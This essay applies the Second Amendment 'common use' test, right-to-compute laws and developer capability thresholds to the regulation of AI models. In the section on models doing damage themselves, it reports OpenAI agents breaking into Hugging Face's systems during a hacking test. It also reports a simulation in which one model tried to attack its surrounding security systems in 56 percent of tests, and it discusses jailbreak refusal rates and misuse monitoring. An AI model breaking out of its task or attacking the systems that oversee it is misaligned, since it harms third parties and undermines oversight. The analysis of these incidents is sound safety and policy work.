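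The group's main evidence is the internet, which governments regulated lightly for an industry of its size. The group estimates that consumers gained tens or even hundreds of trillions of dollars from it, despite real disruption and danger. It contrasts this with nuclear power, where it thinks society set innovation back by 50 years. It wants Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says have raised $125 billion and $190 billion, to spend a small fraction of that money on suing the government, and it regards their cooperation as a surrender.

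A right to create and possess AI would be broader than the common-use test, which the newsletter never mentions, because it would cover a model on the day of its launch or earlier. As courts apply it, the Second Amendment does not protect "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and a powerful new model could easily seem to be both. A company that sued on this ground would be relying on case law that gives the least support to new things.

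The expectation that good uses will outweigh bad ones is also a factual claim, and the internet is a single favourable example chosen with hindsight. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* compares wide access to frontier models to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good people outshoot the bad. The comparison fits pathogens better than software flaws, because a model that finds a flaw in a program also helps the program's owner to repair it, whereas help with making a pathogen does little for the people it would infect.

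*The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025) offers a milder version. Katherine Boyle writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. She points out that only one of the 27 amendments gives Americans a right to a specific piece of technology, and that the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965. She argues that Silicon Valley owes its strength to a national belief that everyone may use technology, and that this belief comes from the Second Amendment. This is an argument about heritage, so a judge could agree with it without ruling for either side. Boyle grants that most technology has no specific constitutional protection, and that technology cases in the Supreme Court usually involve the First or Fourth Amendment.

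No American court appears to have treated an AI model as an "arm". The closest legal writing concerns weapons that contain AI. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2022) imagines home security systems that use AI to identify a threat before using force, and personal drones that guard their owners. A court could decide that such a drone is an arm without deciding whether the model inside it is one.

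It would be hard to fit a model itself into the definition of arms in *Heller*. Bearing Arms' *Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025) quotes the eighteenth-century definition the Court relied on, which covers weapons of offence or armour of defence, including anything a man "takes into his hands" to strike another. The Court also refers to "bearable" arms. A customer of a hosted model sends requests to somebody else's computers and neither keeps nor bears anything. Someone with an open-weight model on a laptop at least keeps a copy, and might call it a weapon if it is good at breaking into networks, but most people use such models to write, program and look things up. US export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition in the early 1990s, but that classification was for trade purposes and did not settle any Second Amendment question.

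The First Amendment route has its own difficulties, but it suits new systems better in one respect, because nobody has to show that many people want the information. A pamphlet with one reader has the same protection as a bestseller. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its argument on the reader's right to receive information and judge it, whether or not a human wrote it. This argument works well for text that a model produces but less well for a model that carries out an attack by itself. Open Source Defense is right that this second kind of system will matter more.

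For now, the common-use test applies to AI only by analogy. A legislature could adopt it as policy, or a court could borrow its reasoning. Either would need to know what results the test gives.

### Three systems under the test

Someone applying the test to AI would first choose the thing to count, then count its users and check that they use it lawfully. If many people do, the test protects it from a ban. If few do, the result depends on the disputed phrase "dangerous and unusual". Justice Alito reads the phrase to mean that the government may ban the thing only if it is both dangerous and rare. But if the old phrase was "dangerous or unusual", rarity alone might be enough.

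Chat assistants easily pass a common-use test. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That is more than three times the population of the United States, so it must include many people in other countries. But if only one user in twenty were an American adult, that would still be 60 million people, over twice the estimated number of AR-15 owners. Actual use is also easier to prove than it is for rifles, because the developer of a hosted assistant can keep a record of every request. However, a court would depend on the developer to produce that record, and the developer would have an interest in the case.

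A developer may supply a model only to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. If 200 organisations have such a model, their staff might bring the number of users to tens of thousands. Hundreds of millions of other people might benefit because the partners use the model to repair software that everybody runs, but those people do not use the model in any ordinary sense. The model is therefore uncommon, and the developer's explanation for not selling it to the public is evidence that it is dangerous. It gets no protection under the test, even though its users are all vetted and its uses are about as reliably lawful as they could be, because lawful use cannot make up for a small number of users.

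Anthropic's own refusal to sell would not be an issue in such a case, because constitutional rights of this kind restrain governments, not companies. The common-use test would matter only if the government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying the 200 partners as well, and even then it would not help them.

An unreleased model has no users or track record, so it automatically counts as rare. If the government must show both danger and rarity, it only has to prove danger, and the dispute is about what the model can do. A harmless new model would remain unrestricted. If rarity alone is enough, the government may ban any new model, including one weaker than the assistants already on a billion phones. Under either reading, counting users doesn't help decide whether to restrict an unreleased model, because wide use can only protect a model and an unreleased one has none.

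### Choosing the unit

Those results depend on agreement about what the "thing" is. Developers release models in numbered versions, group the versions into families, and sell them as assistants that do much the same jobs as their competitors' products. The table shows how the three systems fare when the unit being tested changes.

| Unit | Chat assistant with a billion users | Model for vetted partners | Unreleased model |
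|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Common until the developer replaces it | Uncommon | No users |
| Model family | Common | Common if the public uses a sibling | Common if it succeeds a popular model |
| Capability | Common for everyday abilities | Uncommon until other models match it | Uncommon if the ability is new |
| "AI assistants" as a class | Common | Common | Common |

If a common-use test counts the users of each version separately, the count restarts at every release. The hundreds of millions of people who used the old version do not count towards the new one, even if the two are nearly identical. A government could therefore stop a widely used assistant without banning anything in common use, by banning its next version as soon as it is released. Users would keep the old version only until the developer retired it, and developers retire old versions to save money.

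Counting by family avoids this, but developers decide what belongs to a family when they name their products. If Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, are one family, Fable's users make Mythos count as common, which protects Mythos from restriction even though the developer will not let those users use it. If Anthropic had sold the same two models under unrelated names, Fable's users would not count toward Mythos.

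Counting use by class protects the most systems. If the class is as broad as "AI assistants", people's use of current assistants for tasks such as finding recipes would protect every later assistant, including one that could shut down a hospital's computers on request. The class would stay in common use however capable its newest member became, so a court that adopted it would make capability irrelevant to the test, even for models not yet built.

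The remaining unit is the capability, which means counting the people who have access to a particular ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. This unit best matches the reason people want to restrict models. It also resembles the Third Circuit's choice to put interchangeable rifles in one class. A new model may be interchangeable with an existing one for writing letters but be the only one of the two that can break into a network. It would then belong to a common class for writing letters and a rare class for breaking into networks.

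A general-purpose model has thousands of abilities, and most users never use the dangerous ones. Suppose a billion people have an assistant that can write working attack software, but only ten thousand have ever asked it to. That ability is in common use if possession is enough, as the Third Circuit held for rifles, but rare if only actual use counts. Actual use seems the better measure for a hosted model, because the developer can block one function and leave the rest. The government could then restrict the attack software without taking away the assistant's other uses, which is hardly possible with a rifle. This is far harder with an open-weight model, since users can remove the block from their own copies.

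### Rail guns and the race to become common

Gun-rights writers have noticed that the test puts new weapons at a disadvantage. *The Perennial Problem With 'in Common Use'* (Knighton, 2026) gives the example of the rail gun, which fires a projectile with electromagnets instead of gunpowder. The US Navy has tested large ones and hobbyists build small ones. If a company ever sells a practical model, it will probably be expensive and made mainly for the military, so few civilians will have one. It will be dangerous because it is a weapon and unusual because it is new, so lawmakers could ban it before it spreads. Knighton points to home-made "ghost guns", which people had built for years before several states began to ban them.

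AmmoLand's *Where's My EMP Rifle?* (2025) considers a weapon that would disable hostile robots with an electromagnetic pulse, and expects it to gain legal protection once millions of householders own one. Bearing Arms, another gun-rights site, replied that this only works if regulation comes after those purchases. The same article raises the case of the sword, which was in common use in 1791 but which few households own today. Counting only current owners would remove protection from swords because better weapons replaced them. Likewise, a language model from 2019 that hardly anyone still runs would fail the test, though it is among the least dangerous in existence.

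AI resembles the rail gun when the government restricts a model before many people use it. An early ban or licence keeps the model uncommon, and that rarity then justifies the restriction, as in Justice Breyer's machine-gun example. Even if the model stays uncommon, its abilities might spread if a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equivalent. But the test counts only lawful use, so if the ban covers equivalent models too, the ability could remain legally uncommon even with millions of Americans running the foreign model.

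AI differs from the rail gun when the developer releases a model before regulators act. A gun maker has to build and sell each weapon, and the AR-15 took decades to reach its present numbers. The developer of a popular assistant can switch all its users to a new model overnight, and a small fraction of them may be enough to establish common use. Justice Alito was satisfied with about 200,000 stun-gun owners, and OpenAI could reach that number by giving a new model to one in every 6,000 of the weekly users it claims. A company could describe such a release as a trial and have a constitutional argument the same day.

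Publishing a model's weights would be even more effective, because each lawful user of a downloaded copy would strengthen the case against a later ban. The test would therefore most strongly protect open-weight releases, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

A common-use test would also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that delays a launch at the government's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, gives up the users who would have protected its product, and the government can use the delay to write a ban. A well-advised company would refuse the request and launch at once. Legislators who understood this would try to ban new models before they had any evidence about them. Justice Gorsuch's worry about rushed gun laws applies more strongly to AI, because legislatures would have at least some years to act on guns.

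Under a common-use test, both supporters and opponents of restricting a model would hurry, because either side could gain an advantage by acting before the evidence arrives. If a model becomes common within a week, but testing it and passing a law takes a year, the law will come too late unless lawmakers pass it before the model is tested.

### Possible repairs

One way to fix the common-use test is to presume that new things are protected. Supporters can cite the Supreme Court, which has extended the Second Amendment to bearable arms "that were not in existence" at the founding. The lawyer for the AR-15 owners argued much the same. For AI, the presumption would mean that the government may not restrict a new model until it proves the model dangerous. Companies would gain nothing by racing to collect users, because the test would depend on a model's capability instead of how many people use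 it. But the government would carry the burden of proof, which is hardest to meet for a model that few outsiders have examined. If officials fail to meet it because nobody has run the right tests, and the developer then publishes the weights, better evidence will come too late for a restriction to be effective.

Counting by function would let a new model inherit protection from whatever people already use for the same job. Gorsuch's "lineal descendant" idea would do something similar for guns. This handles ordinary improvements well, since an assistant that translates better than the last one is still a translator. But programmers have had automatic tools for finding software flaws for decades, so a model that finds in an hour what used to take an expert team a year would also inherit full protection, unless someone specifies how well it may do the job. A better rule would protect a new model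 for whatever its predecessors could already do and allow restrictions on any additional ability. That seems to me the most useful of the repairs for hosted models, whose developers can block the additional ability. However, this rule relies on measuring the difference between old and new abilities, and uses the number of users only to show which abilities people already have.

A court could instead ask how people would use a model if they were free to. Justice Thomas reasoned this way about the small nuclear warhead. This approach avoids the circularity, because a ban would not lower the estimate of use. But almost any general-purpose model would pass, because people would find lawful uses for a more capable assistant even if it could also help someone attack a power grid. Expected use therefore does not distinguish dangerous models from others. The judge would also have to rely on a forecast,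 whereas the test's main appeal was that it relied on a record of actual use.

The last repair is a waiting period, during which user numbers do not count for or against a model. A government that restricts a model at launch may not later cite its rarity, and a developer that rushes the model to a million people may not cite those users until the period ends. This addresses the race between restriction and deployment more directly than the other repairs, and it would let companies agree to a short delay without weakening their legal position. The right length is hard to choose because developers replace models so often that a two-year period would outlast most of them, but two weeks would reveal little about rare harms. An open-weight model would have to wait before release, when it has no ordinary users to learn from, so a regulator would need another source of evidence to make use of the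 time.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered protecting access to computing regardless of how many people use it. Montana did so first, and its governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the state and its cities and counties may restrict the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary" and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade association on a similar bill, calls this standard strict scrutiny, which is courts' most demanding test of a law. NetChoice reads the New Hampshire bill as covering everything "from basic software to advanced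 AI".

Montana's act defines a restriction as any law, permit, condition or administrative practice that limits the "common or intended use" of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. The words "or intended" solve the rail-gun problem, because a model that nobody has used yet can still have an intended use. A state licence for new models would therefore need the same justification as a ban on old ones, and all three systems in the earlier example would face one standard. The act would not help people who want a model that its developer refuses to sell them, since the developer is not a government and has not invited them to use it.

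A compelling interest, under the act, is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Montana Legislature listed four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under the control of an AI system has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
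- stopping nuisances from data centres.

Cyberattacks and weapons are missing from the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and a court would surely accept the prevention of mass deaths as an interest of the highest order. A state that wanted to restrict a dangerous model would have more trouble showing that the restriction was "demonstrably necessary". If Montana required companies to vet everyone who buys access to a model that can break into networks, it would have to show that the model has this ability, that vetting would reduce the harm, and that a milder rule, such as blocking the function for unvetted customers, would not work as well. It could probably succeed with good test results, but would probably lose if it had only a forecast, however plausible.

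Supporters such as Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute want this shift in the burden. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, quotes Barkley as saying that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." Montana's law, as enacted, does not require a shutdown mechanism that returns AI systems to human control, although the same article says it does. The law's only safety duty is that operators of critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy after they deploy an AI system to control that infrastructure.

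Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that opposes state limits on local government, objects that nobody has an absolute right to anything. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), she says that her right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting minors and old people who may fall for scams. Montana's list already covers both. She and the law's supporters disagree about whether a legitimate reason should be enough, or whether a town must also prove that it had no less restrictive option. A small town with no AI experts on its staff might be unable to prove that, even when the danger is real.

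The act also rests on different rights from those in the Second Amendment argument. The legislature derived the right to compute from the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution and did not mention arms, which puts the act closer to TechFreedom's position. The operative sentence concerns restrictions that infringe on "fundamental rights to property and free expression", so a state lawyer could argue that a rule on hacking tools infringes neither and is not subject to the strict standard.

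Other states have been slower. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model bill. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as essentially identical to Montana's. In May 2026 Route Fifty counted bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. By June one of New Hampshire's bills had failed to become law and gone to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The state's House had already rejected a constitutional amendment, listed in LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). It used the Second Amendment's phrase to say that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The amendment would have bound later legislatures, whereas Montana's act is an ordinary statute that the next legislature can repeal.

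The Montana act also does not restrict the federal government, because one section provides that it has no effect on federal law. The act had been in force for over a year when the federal export controls of June 2026 cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for everyone, including Montanans.

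## The case for thresholds set by what a model can do

A capability threshold can apply before a model has any users. Supporters of these thresholds think user numbers come too late to guide decisions about the worst harms. AI developers wrote most of the thresholds now in use. In September 2026, OpenAI released its first model to reach the highest level the company had set for cyberattack capability.

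### The argument from first use

The argument has three premises:

1. Some harms are so severe and so hard to reverse that society cannot afford to learn about them from experience.
2. Such a harm can follow from a model's first uses.
3. Adoption figures exist only after release.

If all three premises are true, a test based on adoption comes too late to prevent these harms. The case for governments using capability instead also requires that someone can measure a model's dangerous abilities before release well enough to act on the result.

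Pathogens are the clearest case of severe and irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a contagious disease once it spreads. Most cybercrime is less severe and easier to reverse. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The argument therefore supports thresholds for a few abilities. It does not justify holding back a model for writing biased job advertisements, which people can notice and correct after release.

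The premise about adoption figures is nearly true by definition, but a developer can forecast those figures. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it knows roughly how many people will use it. Nobody can know in advance what those people will do with it, so the premise is stronger as a claim about track records than about user numbers. A staged release produces a short track record, but how a thousand careful partners use a model reveals little about what criminals would do with it.

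A model's first uses can lead to harm if one of the first users tries to cause it, or if the model causes it without being asked to. The number of users affects these two cases differently.

### When people misuse a model

For misuse, a simple formula shows what the number of users contributes:

expected harm = users × chance that a user attempts harm × chance of success × damage

If one user in a million attempts a serious attack, a thousand users produce 0.001 expected attempts and a billion users produce 1,000. The table adds two more invented assumptions, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and that a successful attack does either $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage.

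| Users | Expected attempts | Expected harm at $1 billion per success | Expected harm at $1 trillion per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 million | 1 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |

The number of users matters only once a model has the ability to help cause a given kind of harm, because risk depends on the number of users multiplied by the chance of success. A model with that ability is a million times more dangerous with a billion users than with a thousand, but if the chance of success is zero, even a billion users do no harm of that kind.

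The chance that a user attempts harm also varies, because people who want to attack something look for the model that can help them. If ten of the first thousand users are criminals who each make one attempt, they produce as many attempts as ten million ordinary users would. A popular hosted product also has many users from the start. The first uses are therefore less safe than the top row of the table suggests.

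A capability threshold makes most sense as the point at which somebody has to start controlling who can use the model. Vetting users reduces both their number and the share who intend harm.

### When the model itself does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, and an unreleased, unnamed model that played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated.

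The unreleased model had no customers, so a restriction based on customer numbers would not have applied to it. For harm of this kind, the first two terms of the formula become the number of times the model runs and the chance that it does something unauthorised in a run. The developer's own training and testing count as runs, but release still matters because customers add many more runs.

OpenAI retested its safeguards after the break-in and believes the ones on its released products would have prevented it. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands, and a rule that applied only at release would have missed the problem.

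The incident also shows that a capability threshold leaves out how a model tends to behave. OpenAI later gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. These are OpenAI's simulations of its own products, but they illustrate that a model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its ability. Greater ability makes bad behaviour more harmful, which is a reason to demand better evidence of good behaviour.

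### The levels that developers have set

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

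The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from the companies' policies of 2025 and early 2026.

| Level | What the model can do | Models the companies have assessed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | GPT-5.5 reached it |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra reached it |
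| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, as a precaution |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help | OpenAI's tests were meant to rule it out for GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed it, as a precaution |
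| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help expert teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 | Claude Mythos Preview did not cross it |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level |

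OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, while Google's describe how much harm it would add. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's level. OpenAI's High level for biology combines both approaches, because it compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021.

Some thresholds are worded too loosely to apply. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also said that many models already give expert teams the "significant help" described in CB-2, if the text is read literally. It would probably revise the text, it said, because this reading did not match the risk it had in mind.

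The levels trigger different responses. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against theft of the model and against universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules on almost any subject. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes these measures and reports that Google sped up its safety work after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning level.

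Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026. An earlier version had left the level of such a threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped it. About two weeks later, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and launched it with extra safeguards and a vetted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues use this contrast to argue for a common threshold. But the company without a threshold imposed the stricter limit, so a company can be cautious without a written one. A written threshold does let outsiders know in advance when to expect some response.

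### What Critical meant for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model "irrespective of deployment plans". According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules also call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified such safeguards.

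On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for stronger safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold alone would have caused.

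OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

The safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring that can stop a task, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) and OpenAI. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.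 If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and uses separate programs to detect misuse.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, two days after the designation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October and two GPT-6.2 models in November, all rated Critical and available to paying customers. OpenAI's example of a job for Terra is entering invoices into accounting software. In practice, the highest level led to a short delay, tighter internal security and a public version with reduced features, and it now covers ordinary office products.

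Whether this is a success depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI judges that itself. An internal group of leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and senior management makes the final decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The 2025 critique called the equivalent wording for the High threshold "super vague", which is somewhat fair because the same phrase would fit any level of danger.

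### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries use such rules. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

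In principle, it is better to limit risk than capability, because vetting customers lowers the risk from a model without changing what it can do. A risk threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. But a risk threshold requires a reliable estimate of risk, and nobody has good figures for how often terrorists would use an AI model or how often they would succeed. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

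Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which abilities would push risk above that level, and companies test their models for those abilities. This keeps day-to-day decisions simple and gives the capability thresholds a justification, which most now lack. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is still a moral choice about how to weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make it.

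### An attempt to derive common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out this programme in July 2026, so that outsiders could compare companies and check whether a model had crossed a threshold. They produced a threshold for cyberattacks and one for automated AI research, but none for biological weapons.

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and give each one a number of attempts, a chance of success and an amount of damage. They then estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would bring, and how many of those would succeed. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, 10 percent more because of AI, a 60 percent success rate for the extra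 attempts, and $4 million of damage each time:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten kinds total $67.9 billion if the public can use the model. A multiplier adjusts that figure for other ways of releasing the model.

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
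| Vetted access | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with the $1 billion in the California law. To keep the total below that amount, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what public access allows. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident and the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

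The calculation rests on little evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Apart from the total cost of cybercrime and a few test results, the inputs are the authors' judgements. Open weights come out twice as harmful as public access because the authors chose a multiplier of two. Two ways of estimating the success rate for attacks on large companies gave 60 percent and 8.4 percent. The calculation also assumes that AI does nothing for defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simple crimes such as phishing, the total would drop to $30.7 billion. Other choices lower the estimate. The calculation applies AI's help only to the extra attempts, and if the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50, that alone would add $20 billion.

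The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, where even the low end of the interval for added harm is far above $1 billion. But by the same calculation, an older model that could not complete any complex attack would add $49.9 billion in harm, because it would still help with phishing and fraud. A $1 billion limit would therefore have covered models that people have used for years, and it does not explain why the threshold should be where the paper puts it.

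A model crosses the proposed threshold when it can complete a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The limit has to be fixed because models succeed more often when they can work longer. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six. The proposal also includes higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems.

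They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't put a model over the threshold. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The result then depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and a 95 percent chance in sixty. Requiring several successes would be a more robust rule.

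The paper divides a biological weapons attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage. A model that doubles the chance of success in planning doubles the overall chance, but that chance stays small if hardly anyone can turn the agent into a usable weapon. Good tests exist mainly for the earlier, more theoretical stages. Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write a complete protocol. People did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set as a warning sign. It judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no error margins, so these differences may be noise.

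The paper concludes that no one can yet set a numerical threshold for biology. It describes what a threshold would need, including expert estimates of how much AI helps with acquiring, preparing and delivering a biological agent. This is a problem for the argument from first use, which is strongest for pathogens because their harm is the least reversible. Companies that act on biological thresholds today do so mostly as a precaution, when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed one.

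For automated AI research, the authors measure the pace of progress. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is double the usual rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both describe the same gain over the normal trend:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

The paper applies OpenAI's version of the threshold to an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 with Mythos Preview 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, well below the threshold of five. This test can only detect a speedup after it has begun, and it can't identify whether AI was the cause. Faster progress might justify more caution whatever the cause.

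### Lawful uses

Most dangerous skills also have lawful uses, so a threshold that ignores users' intent will restrict defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI concedes that its own safeguards do this. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in 53.5 percent of attempts in one test, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet customers find the newer model less useful for permitted security work because its default limits are stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may also interrupt work unrelated to security.

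Supporters can reply that a threshold only determines when safeguards are necessary, and that vetted access can give defenders the full model. Vetted access works well for a large security company, but less well for a student or for a volunteer who maintains free software and has no employer to vouch for her. The objection has less force in biology, where relatively few people have a lawful reason to modify dangerous pathogens and most of them work in institutions that can confirm it. So the case for a strict response when a model reaches a threshold is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the cyber thresholds are easier to test.

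### Levels that age

A fixed threshold can become too strict as defences improve. A model that can break into most company networks today may be harmless once those companies have repaired their software. A threshold can be worded to allow for this. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "hardened" systems, so it becomes harder to reach as those systems get harder to attack, whereas a threshold tied to one simulated network doesn't change when real networks improve.

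The other solution is to revise the threshold, but the company revising it usually has a model waiting to be released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the Critical level. A company in that position might tighten or loosen its rules, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was making an honest correction or serving its own interests. Regular reviews on dates set in advance would reduce that suspicion. A threshold can also become too high over time. Anterola and colleagues note that laboratory automation is reducing the practical obstacles to making biological weapons, which would be a reason to lower a threshold.

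### Who sets the level

Whoever sets a threshold gains power over others. A company that sets its own can decide which customers get the full model and, if its standard becomes the industry's, burden its competitors. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of common capability thresholds and said developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each one. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants common rules that give no one a monopoly, so that careful developers do not lose business to careless ones.

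That is a fair reason for common rules, but the proposed measure would favour the company that proposed it. OpenAI wants to combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

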